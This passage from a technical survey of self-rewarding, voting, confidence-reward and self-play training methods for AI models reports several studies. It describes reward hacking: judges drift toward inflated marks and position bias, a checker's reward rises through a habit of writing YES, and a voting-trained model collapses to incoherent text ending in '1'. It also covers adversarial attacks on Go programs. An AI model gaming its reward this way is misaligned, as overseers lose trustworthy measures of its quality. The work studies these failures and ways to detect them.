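Yuan and colleagues' loop trains the model to write better answers, but after the first iteration it never directly trains the model to judge. Meta-Rewarding adds a third role for the same model, the meta-judge. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and marks each one 11 times. For the answer whose marks vary most, the meta-judge compares the written judgements two at a time, in both orders. The results give each judgement a rating, as in chess. The judgements with the highest and lowest ratings form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs as well as on pairs of answers.

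After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding with the same length control. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points, so that difference could be due to chance.

The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. When two judgements gave different marks, it chose the judgement with the higher mark 63% of the time before training and 98% of the time after one round. When the marks were the same, it chose the judgement shown first 88% of the time, up from 48%.

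Training on these choices made the judge give higher marks. When the researchers had it mark answers written by the original, untrained model, the average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Since the original model was still writing the answers, the rise came from the judge. If the loop had compared versions by the average mark each gave itself, it would have recorded a large improvement even with no change in the answers.

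Scores that cluster near 5 make good answers harder to tell apart, although raising every score by the same amount would not change the ranking. The researchers stopped training the judge after the first two rounds and trained only answer writing in the last two. They also report that the judge improved little at assessing text the model had not written.

### Rankings that change from one version to the next

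A self-rewarding loop has no correct answers to check its judge against, but it can check whether the judge is consistent. Zhou, Guo and colleagues compared a model's two internal judges, the rubric and the implicit reward, on newly generated pairs of answers. In a basic Mistral model with 7 billion weights, the two disagreed on 50–52% of the pairs, about as often as if one of them had guessed at random. On a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences, this model's rubric judge was right only about 50% of the time.

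Their fix trains the two judges to agree and uses only the pairs on which they do. It also averages over four versions of the judging prompt and penalises length, although the answers still doubled in length. Three rounds raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding ended at 10.7%. Removing any one part of the method from the last round lowered the result by at most 2.5 points, so no single part explains the gain.

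*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares the current model's rankings of answers with the previous version's. It scores answers with the implicit reward because models of this size are poor at using a rubric. Under ordinary self-rewarding, the first two versions of a Llama 3 model put only 39% of answer pairs in the same order. The two versions picked the same best and worst answers out of five for 3% of prompts, compared with 5% expected from random picks.

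CREAM turns this measurement into a weight C, the share of pairs that the two versions order the same way, averaged over all prompts. The loss is C times the normal DPO loss plus (1 − C) times the loss with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. If C is 1, the model trains as usual. If C is 0.5, training pushes the model toward preferring neither answer. The table gives average accuracy on five question-answering and maths benchmarks for models trained from the same first version.

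| Version | Ordinary self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| 2 | 80.99% | 81.72% |
| 3 | 80.71% | 83.37% |
| 4 | 79.32% | 83.65% |
| 5 | 75.55% | 83.08% |
| 6 | 68.59% | 82.73% |

These benchmarks have known answers, so the decline under ordinary self-rewarding is a real loss of ability on these tasks. An acceptance rule that tested each version on a small set of such questions could have stopped the loop after the second version. CREAM prevents the collapse, but it stops improving after version 4.

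However, a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. One that always favours the longer answer will produce very stable rankings, and even CREAM's judge ranked no more than about 70% of pairs correctly. Majority-vote rewards, which treat a model's most common answer as the right one, have a similar weakness.

### Answers that become too much alike

As a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an outside model to score the preferred and rejected answers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The difference in quality between the two shrank by a factor of nine over four rounds of self-rewarding.

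This weakens training because of how DPO changes the weights. Writing r̂ for the expression inside σ in the loss, the gradient is:

∇L = −β (1 − σ(r̂)) × [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

Each of the two terms in square brackets is the direction in which to move the weights to make one of the answers more likely. If the answers are nearly identical, the directions are too, and their difference is close to zero. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers, so learning stops when that distance goes to zero.

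Losing the training signal only stops the model from improving, which would be fine if its answers were all equally good. But as the signal weakens, before it disappears, errors in judging have more influence. In the length example, a bonus of 0.3 points cannot reverse the ranking of two answers whose true scores differ by 2 points, but it can when they differ by 0.2.

The repair also uses answers from earlier and later versions of the model. If the initial model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst, it becomes the rejected answer in the training pair. The loop then trains a temporary successor on these pairs. If the successor's best answer scores higher than the current model's best, it becomes the preferred answer. The final training for the round starts again from the current model, using the improved pairs.

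Two rounds of this method take about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. Its length-controlled win rate reached 27.9%, against 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. Using the old rejected answers without the temporary successor gave 25.7% after four rounds, so the old answers account for most of the gain. The advantage was smaller for a model with 70 billion weights, at 38.7% against 35.6%.

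### Learning to say yes

The two roles of a self-rewarding model can also interfere with each other through individual words. In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) train a judge that reads an answer and a list of rules, explains its reasoning, and writes YES or NO for each rule. A copy of the same model, updated after every training step, checks the reasoning and supplies the reward.

In the first design, the checker also wrote YES or NO, and the reward was the share of its verdicts that were YES. Because the judge and checker shared weights and an answer format, training that made the judge more likely to write YES made the checker more likely to write it too. The reward rose while the judge's accuracy stalled. Liu and colleagues describe the checker's score as S = aU + bB + ε, where U is the true quality of the reasoning, B is the general tendency to write YES, and ε is noise.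 In this design, raising B is the easiest way to raise S.

The researchers changed the checker's output to a single score from 0 to 4. After that, the habit of writing YES no longer directly raised the reward, and accuracy rose along with the reward. On questions with human-verified labels, accuracy improved by 12.9 points for a model with 9 billion weights and by 3.9 points for one with 27 billion. The researchers don't claim that the new format removes every shortcut.

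The loop still needs a stopping rule. Late in training, the judge's accuracy on these questions kept rising while the checker's marks became less reliable. Liu and colleagues therefore monitor V = (A + 2(1 − e))/3, where A is the judge's accuracy and e is the checker's average error as a fraction of the full mark. The error counts double because the training compares two marks, and both can be wrong. Suppose A rises from 0.80 to 0.84 while e rises from 0.10 to 0.20. V falls from 0.87 to 0.81, so the earlier version scores higher. The researchers calculate A and e from human labels for 100 prompts. These labels never enter the reward, but they affect which version the researchers keep, so the system's evaluation does not come entirely from itself.

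### Should the judge change along with the model?

Liu and colleagues found that a checker updated along with the judge worked better than a frozen one. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found conditions in which updating the judge causes most of the damage. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to answer safely, used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the standard of correctness, and deliberately altered some of the marks the model gave itself.

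When the model's marks initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. When the researchers reduced the agreement to 72.1%, quality fell 13.3 points. To find out why, they repeated the training with a frozen judge. The first update was identical in both runs, but after it, quality fell another 12.8 points with the changing judge and only 0.1 points with the frozen one. Most of the decline therefore came from the judge getting worse as it was trained on its own bad marks, and so giving more bad marks.

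This can also happen without deliberate errors. Ordinary self-rewarding reduced the answer quality of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 88.6% to 45.4%, while three stronger models improved. At the start, the weaker model's grades had agreed with GPT-5's only 71.8% of the time. Changing only the training questions could make the stronger models deteriorate too.

Zhu and colleagues' repair removes part of each weight update that would change the judge's verdicts on 16 sample answers. With this repair, the small model finished at 84.4%, below where it began, and the stronger models kept nearly all their gains.

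These findings are compatible with Liu and colleagues' if further training improves a judge that is already accurate enough and otherwise makes it worse. How accurate it must be depends on the model and the task, and finding out requires some grades from a trusted source other than the model. Most of the failures described here come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they may be less common in much larger models.

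### What the convergence theory proves

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor initial model. Their error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per round, and the initial model's influence decays exponentially with the number of rounds.

The proof rewards an answer by log π_t(y|x), the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, rather than by Yuan and colleagues' rubric. It assumes that training can reach the ideal result of an update. It also assumes that in every round, the model's most probable answer has at least some minimum probability and stays ahead of the second most probable by a fixed margin.

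This theory defines success by the model's confidence in its own answer. In the theorem about a single round, the model fails on a prompt if it gives the answer it scores highest a probability of 1/2 or less. A model that is 99% confident in a wrong answer therefore counts as a success.

Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to a wrong answer and 40% to the right one. In the idealised update with β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The wrong answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, so the model becomes more consistent, as the theory predicts, but less accurate.

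The result is therefore most relevant where a model's preferred answer is usually right. Fu and colleagues cite reasoning tasks where such rewards have outperformed trained reward models. The result does not show that rubric scores improve over time, nor does it contradict the collapses that other researchers measured.

Long answers are a further difficulty. The theory measures a model's starting point by κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of its favourite answer. Fu and colleagues show that the worst-case failure rate after a single round is at least about √(κ₀ log|Π| / n), where |Π| is the number of models the training can choose from. If the model gives each successive word of a 100-word favourite answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, and κ₀ is about 38,000. For a 300-word answer, κ₀ is about 50 trillion.

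## Agreement and confidence as substitutes for a correct answer

Two methods are simpler than self-rewarding because they don't need a rubric or a model with some skill at using one. One has the model answer the same question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. The other rewards the answers that the model gives most confidently. Researchers use both mainly in mathematics, where a program can easily compare final answers. Neither method adds outside information, so any improvement must come from what the model already contains.

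### When checking is easier than answering

One possible source is the model's ability to check. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, however long it took to fill in. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain from checking its own answers, which they call the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers, g is the model that checks, and J is the average true quality of the answers. The checker gives each answer a score û_g, and w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. So f[w(û_g)] stands for the answers that remain after the check. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

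Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 50 times. If its check passes 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, 67% of the answers that pass are right, a gap of 17 percentage points over the original 50%. If the check passes 20 of each, the gap is zero, and training on the answers that passed would not make the model more accurate. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the difference between the model's original accuracy and 100%. In the first example, the relative gap is 17 out of 50, or about a third.

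They sampled 128 answers per question from models of many sizes. The table gives results for three models in Alibaba's Qwen-2 family, with a different checking method for each task.

| Task | 0.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 26.2% right, gap 0.6 points | 76.4% right, gap 2.0 | 81.7% right, gap 2.1 |
| Trivia | 6.5% right, gap −0.1 | 29.1% right, gap 0.8 | 41.5% right, gap 0.3 |
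| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | 0.7% right, gap −0.1 | 2.1% right, gap −0.1 | 8.8% right, gap 17.0 |

Checking hardly helps with trivia, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, but only the largest of these models could check them, and doing so would have nearly tripled its accuracy. In maths, the relative gap rose from 1.6% for the smallest model to 14.3% for the largest. Song and colleagues suggest that this gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in training, although models trained further to follow instructions did not always fit this pattern.

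How a model checks its answers also matters. A 14-billion-parameter model lost 5.6 points on school maths when it kept only the 20% of its answers that it rated most likely to be correct, but gained 1.8 points when it reasoned about each answer before passing or failing it.

When the researchers trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The models' answers also became less varied, so a large set of attempts was less likely to include a correct one. This did not happen when the researchers filtered with the true answers, so the likely cause is that the models settled on wrong answers that passed their own checks.

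### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can get better without learning anything new. A language model writes one word at a time, and choosing the likeliest word at each step doesn't always produce the likeliest answer. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A has four equally likely continuations, so each complete answer starting with A has a probability of 0.15. After B, the model continues the same way 90% of the time, which gives that answer a probability of 0.36. A model that chooses the likeliest word at each step starts with A and ends up with an answer less than half as likely as the best one.

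A model can easily calculate the probability of a finished answer, but finding the most likely of all possible answers can take too long to be practical. Huang and colleagues use the word "sharpening" for training that shifts a model towards answers it already rates highly. In the simplest version, the model writes many answers to each question and is then trained only on the most probable one.

With 50 answers per question, this raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini by 19% on hard maths problems, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school maths. These are relative gains over the original model choosing the most likely word at each step, and they are slightly overstated because they come from the best version saved during training. Probability can also be misleading. Short answers tend to have higher probabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse on school maths when it had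 more answers to choose from, because the short ones left out the reasoning.

On this account, self-training makes a model do reliably what it could already do some of the time. That may be worth a lot in practice, since nearly all the models in these experiments found the right answer to most questions at least once in 50 attempts. But sharpening can't be expected to supply a fact or technique that the model lacks. It also needs more data when the preferred answer is improbable, as self-rewarding does in Fu and colleagues' theory. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities can avoid this.

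### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use voting to train a model on the very questions it will be tested on, without seeing the answers. They call this test-time reinforcement learning. For each question:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. The program takes 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label, and 0 if not.
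4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely.

When the same question comes up again, the changed model votes afresh, so the label can change.

Whether this helps depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose a question has two possible answers and five solutions vote. If each solution has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is:

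10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 68%

Suppose a model answers a two-choice question five times independently, and training rewards the majority answer. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so training usually strengthens the wrong answer. With 65 answers instead of five, the majority is right about 95% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on such a reward pushes the probability of the model's initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

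Most maths problems have many possible wrong answers, so the right answer can win a vote without a majority. If it gets 30% of the votes, it will win when the other votes are scattered across different wrong answers, but lose when more than 30% of the solutions give the same wrong answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that many solutions can make the same mistake on complex problems.

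Zuo and colleagues argue that even a wrong label can be useful. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, the labels for one Qwen model were initially right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. If the true answer is 7 and the vote picks 5, a solution that answers 9 still correctly gets a 0. This explanation is correct but limited. The model solved only about 13% of these problems per attempt, so a rule that gave every solution a 0 would have been right about 87% of the time, which is close to 92%. Also, when the label is wrong, every solution that earns a 1 is wrong.

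The results were nevertheless good on most maths tests. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC (an easier competition) | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
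| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | Not reported |

Gains were smaller on harder problems. When the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematical ability. On the easiest level, the average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 624. The original model may have lost points because some of its solutions reached the 3,072-token limit before giving an answer.

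### Rewarding confidence

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare. A confidence reward doesn't, so it can also apply to code or essays. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, which uses a measure called self-certainty as its only reward. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the formula for an answer y to a question x:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) × Σ_t KL(U ‖ π_θ(· | x, y_<t))

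At each position t, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. U gives them all the same probability, and KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from U. The reward is the average of this distance over all |y| positions. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50–50 split scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.51 and a 99–1 split scores 1.61. The model writes answers to each question, and training changes the weights to make the more confident ones more likely. Related methods reward low entropy, which means the model concentrates its probability on a few options, either token by token or over whole answers.

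A model trained with Intuitor did as well on maths as one trained with correct answers, and about as well or sometimes better on code. Confidence is evidently a useful signal at the start of training. But a confident wrong answer counts as much as a confident right one, as it does in Fu and colleagues' measure of success.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) continued training with voting for long enough to see it fail. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on large sets of problems, treating the most common answer among 32 solutions to each problem as correct, and tested it on three sets of competition problems outside its training data. For comparison, they trained the same model with the true answers.

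On two of the training sets, training with voting did about as well as training with true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, voting roughly doubled the model's accuracy at first. Performance peaked after 400–600 training steps, at about 75% of the final performance with true answers, and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept producing gains.

Agreement jumped just as accuracy fell. By step 1,200, the model was answering every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. This earns the highest possible reward, because when all 32 solutions end in 1, they all match the majority vote. Under an acceptance rule based on agreement, the collapsed model would have scored higher than every earlier version. A model with 14 billion weights also collapsed on DAPO, and the smaller model collapsed on one of the easier sets when trained for more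 than two passes through the data.

Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 AIME problems alone. The algorithm strengthens a solution according to its reward minus the average reward for that problem. Once all 32 solutions to a problem agree, every reward equals the average, so learning stops. The model soon reaches this point on all 30 problems and keeps whatever answers it has settled on, right or wrong. The researchers think that with a large training set, new problems keep pushing the model toward agreement until it finds a single answer it can give to all of them.

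Confidence rewards can do wider damage than voting. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models before and after their maths training collapsed. Those trained on self-certainty or entropy also got worse at code and general knowledge questions, while those trained by voting stayed about the same. This is probably because voting rewards only the final answer, so a model can exploit the reward without changing its reasoning much. A confidence reward applies to every token and can distort everything the model writes.

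### Delaying or detecting the collapse

A small set of correct answers is enough to catch this failure. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. This was also close to the best stopping point for the other tests.

They also tried two remedies that need no correct answers. In the first, the original model voted once on every problem, and those votes served as the labels throughout training. Training stayed stable, and the results were about as good as with fresh votes. This counts against Zuo and colleagues' view that fresh votes are an important source of improvement, though the smaller test sets Zuo and colleagues used may behave differently. In the second, the model trained only on the one-third of problems where its solutions agreed most. It did not collapse in three passes through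 these problems, and it did about as well as a model trained with true answers on the full set. But agreement quickly reached about 90%, which left little to learn from, so this remedy may only postpone the collapse.

Later methods aim to make the label more reliable. Co-rewarding compares a model's answers across reworded versions of a question and takes labels from a teacher model that changes more slowly than the model being trained. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement on it is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong to narrow the choice without picking one as correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which monitors the votes for signs that the right answer is disappearing and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over. According to the survey, such safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward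 still depends on the model's existing beliefs.

Another approach is to reward the model for giving varied answers, so that it doesn't commit to one too early. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if this extra reward treats all answers alike, it can't change their ranking. A wrong answer that leads by 60% to 40% might end up leading by only 55% to 45%, but it would still win the vote. The model would still sometimes give the right answer, so a method other than voting could select it.

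In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a check with an outside tool can overturn a popular wrong answer before it gains more votes. This addresses the cause of the failure because the tool's result doesn't depend on the model's own judgment, but it works only where a suitable tool exists. Where there is none, researchers still have no formal account of when a model's own labels can be trusted, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

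### Which gains survive comparison with controls

The evidence is strongest for mathematics, where training on answers chosen by vote worked as well as training on true answers for several sets of problems, at least for a while. Zuo and colleagues also found that training on one maths test raised scores on the others, so the models were not just memorising their own answers. On science questions, the changes in the table range from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. For trivia, there is little reason to expect any gain, because there is no generation-verification gap.

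An alternative that takes less compute than training is to sample several answers from the original model and use the most common one. When Shafayat and colleagues compared the majority answers before and after training on the test questions, the improvement was fairly small. Zuo and colleagues report a larger gain for one small model, whose single attempts after training beat its original majority answers by over 20 points on AMC. Training therefore sometimes improves accuracy beyond what voting achieves, as well as saving the compute that voting takes, but the size of the gain varies with the set-up.

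A tougher control is to reward solutions at random. If a model improves just as much, the votes did not cause the improvement. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards could substantially raise the maths scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but often failed to help Llama models. Zuo and colleagues cite that work as their reason for testing more model families, but their main comparisons don't include a random reward. This leaves some doubt about their largest gains, which came from the same Qwen model. The gains for Llama and Mistral models, such as Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, are smaller but harder to attribute to something other than the votes.

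## Self-play and winning against earlier versions

In self-play, a program plays against a copy or an earlier version of itself. In a board game, the rules determine the winner, however highly the program rated its position. The rules therefore provide an outside check that votes and confidence lack.

However, a win rate measures a program's strength only relative to its opponent. A program that plays an exact copy of itself wins half its games, whether it is a beginner or a champion, so the win rate shows progress only when a new version plays an old one.

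### AlphaGo Zero's acceptance rule

DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from random play, knowing only the rules. Given a board position, its neural network estimates a probability for each move and forecasts the winner. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore likely continuations and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its forecasts towards the actual results.

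Every 1,000 training steps, the newest network became a candidate. It played 400 games against the incumbent, with 1,600 simulated continuations per move on each side, and replaced the incumbent if it won 55% of the games. The incumbent generated the training games, 25,000 at a time.

Players usually express such results as Elo ratings, which put every player on one scale of strength. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is:

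E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1. Solving for d gives d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)), so E = 0.55 corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points.

The threshold of 55% is 220 wins out of 400 games. An equally strong candidate wins 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so it passes only if it scores at least two standard deviations above its average. The table shows how often candidates of different strengths would win at least 220 games.

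| Candidate's true win rate | Elo difference | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | −14 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0 | 2.6% |
| 52% | +14 | 12% |
| 55% | +35 | 52% |
| 60% | +70 | 98% |

If the rule requires more than 220 wins, as DeepMind's description suggests, an equally strong candidate passes 2.0% of the time. If the rule accepted any majority, that candidate would pass 48% of the time. These figures assume independent games. In the test games, each player always chose the move its search had explored most, so some games may have been nearly identical, which would make passing by luck more common.

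The rule is good at keeping out worse candidates, but it often rejects ones that are only slightly better. These rejections matter less than they would in most self-modifying systems, because the test only decided which network generated the training games. Training continued from a failed candidate's weights, so small gains could add up until a later candidate passed.

### Why AlphaZero dropped the test

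AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), has no such test. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe a single network that is updated continually and always generates the next games with its latest weights. The only reason they give for dropping the test is that the program no longer has to wait for an iteration to finish.

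The change makes sense because a network slightly weaker than the best one so far still produces useful games. The search improves on its moves, and the rules still determine the winner correctly. The test probably took little compute, at 400 games compared with 25,000 for training, so the change likely saved mainly time.

AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Dropping the test evidently did not prevent strong play, but AlphaZero also differed in other ways, so the match does not show that the test was useless. Silver and colleagues also played AlphaZero against unrelated programs, which gives better evidence of general strength than any number of wins over its own earlier versions. AlphaZero won 28 games against the chess program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Against the shogi program Elmo, it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost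 8.

### Why beating a predecessor may not be progress

Elo ratings assume that strength is a single quantity. If A beats B in 55% of games and B beats C in 55%, the formula predicts that A will beat C in about 60%. If each of ten successors beats the version before it in 55% of games, the formula predicts that the last will beat the original in 88%.

Comparing each candidate only with the incumbent can fail when wins are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose there are three versions of a program, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 55% of games. The loop could go from C to B to A and back to C, recording three improvements totaling about 105 Elo points while ending with the program it started with. Testing each candidate against a range of earlier versions as well as the latest would expose this particular cycle.

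Games against earlier versions would not expose a weakness that every version shares. Ratings from games within one family rank only the members of that family, and they can keep rising while every member remains helpless against some outside style of play. DeepMind (2017) rated AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000 and the version that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol at about 3,700. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,300 points lower should win about one game in 1,800. The older versions had played top professionals, so these ratings were partly based on play outside the family. Still, the prediction applies to opponents who play roughly as the rated players do.

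The family of versions also determines which positions come up. If no version steers the game towards a certain kind of position, the network gets little practice at it, and the win rate gives almost no information about how well the network would handle it.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a freely available program that learned Go largely through self-play, had a weakness of this kind. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained another program, the adversary, specifically to beat it. The adversary's most effective attack involves a ring of stones that KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save them.

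A Go program's strength depends on its visits, roughly the number of positions it searches before each move. With one visit, which amounts to playing without a search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits, it lost 973 of 1,000. A larger KataGo network lost all 50 games at 200 visits. KataGo's long record of improvement over its predecessors had not revealed this weakness.

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which adds positions from the attack to the program's training. After this retraining, KataGo lost only 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) to the original adversary when it played without search, and none of 400 when it searched. But after further training, the adversary could beat the retrained networks too, including in a game where KataGo used 100,000 visits per move. The adversary still used a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

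In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two newer attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games against the updated program at 65,536 visits. The original attack won 97%, but KataGo was then searching one-sixteenth as many positions, and more search generally makes these attacks less successful. Adversarial training probably made the weakness harder to exploit but did not remove it.

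The first retrained KataGo shows how misleading a fixed test can be. Retraining cut its losses to the old adversary from 97% or more to almost nothing, but testing with an adversary that could adapt showed that the defence had mostly changed which ring would work. To find out whether each candidate was more robust, a developer would have to train a new attacker against it, which takes far more computation than replaying an old attack.

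### Learning to match a set of examples

No rules determine which of two essays is better, so self-play between language models needs another way to pick the winner. One option is to use a fixed set of good answers. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SPIN. The incumbent, called the opponent, answers prompts from a dataset that already contains good answers. The new version, called the main player, learns to tell the dataset's answers from the incumbent's, then becomes the opponent in the next round.

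One model can fill both roles because the main player judges answers by DPO's implicit reward, which comes from its own probabilities. The training loss is the usual DPO loss, but the dataset's answer is always preferred and the incumbent's always rejected, so no model has to grade them.

The game ends when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. The preferred and rejected answers then share one distribution, so no change to the weights can favour one over the other on average. Because the loss is convex (it curves upwards), its average cannot fall below 0.693, its value at zero preference, and the current model already achieves this.

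Under ideal training, each round multiplies the model's probability for an answer by (p_data / p_t)^(1/λ), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Here p_data is the answer's frequency in the dataset, p_t is the model's current probability for it, and λ controls the step size. Suppose the dataset gives answer A to a question 80% of the time and B otherwise, while the model gives A 20% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's share of A rises to 50%, then 67%, then 74%. The gains keep shrinking, and the share never exceeds 80%, even if A is always right.

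Chen, Deng and colleagues used a model with 7 billion weights and 50,000 prompts from a dataset it had already trained on. The model's average on six public benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 in four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about 1.04. Two more passes of ordinary training on the dataset added less than one point, so the comparison with the model's own answers contributed to the gain.

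Chen, Deng and colleagues describe the target as human data and acknowledge that it limits how well the method can perform. In these experiments, though, OpenAI's models had written the dialogues in the dataset, so the results show that a small model can get closer to a stronger model's answers. SPIN therefore measures how closely an answer resembles the dataset's, and a better answer than the dataset's would count as a failure to match it.

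### Python as the referee

A computer can check the answers to some questions about code, so those answers can be judged without a set of examples. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model in two roles: a proposer that invents programming puzzles and a solver that tries to answer them. A code executor, which runs Python programs, checks both the puzzles and the answers.

Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from that input. Take a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates:

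- **Deduction:** given the program and the input [3, 1, 3], predict the output, [1, 3].
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output [1, 3], find an input that produces it. Any such input counts.
- **Induction:** given a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, write the program. Further pairs, which the solver has not seen, test it.

Before a puzzle enters training, the executor runs the program to check that it works, uses no software packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output twice. The recorded output becomes the answer key.

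The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. For a valid puzzle, the proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise. This formula gives the highest reward for the hardest puzzles that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours puzzles of moderate difficulty. The proposer gets 0.875 for a puzzle solved once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one solved four times.

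Neither reward can show whether the model is improving, because the puzzles change along with it. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the models on standard coding and maths benchmarks not used in training. A Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on the combined average. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems, including 57,000 in mathematics, scored 48.6. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 13.2 at 14 billion.

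Most of the 7-billion-weight model's gain was in maths, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Some of this gain may reflect ability the model already had, since a version of the same Qwen model given ordinary instruction training scored 37.0 without any self-play. The method helped a Llama model with 8 billion weights less. That model gained 3.2 points from self-play, compared with 4.5 from training on human-selected problems.

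Python guarantees that the answers are right, but it cannot determine whether a puzzle is worth solving. The difficulty reward serves as a proxy for a puzzle's value, but a pointless, fiddly program can score as high as an instructive one.

### A vote as the referee

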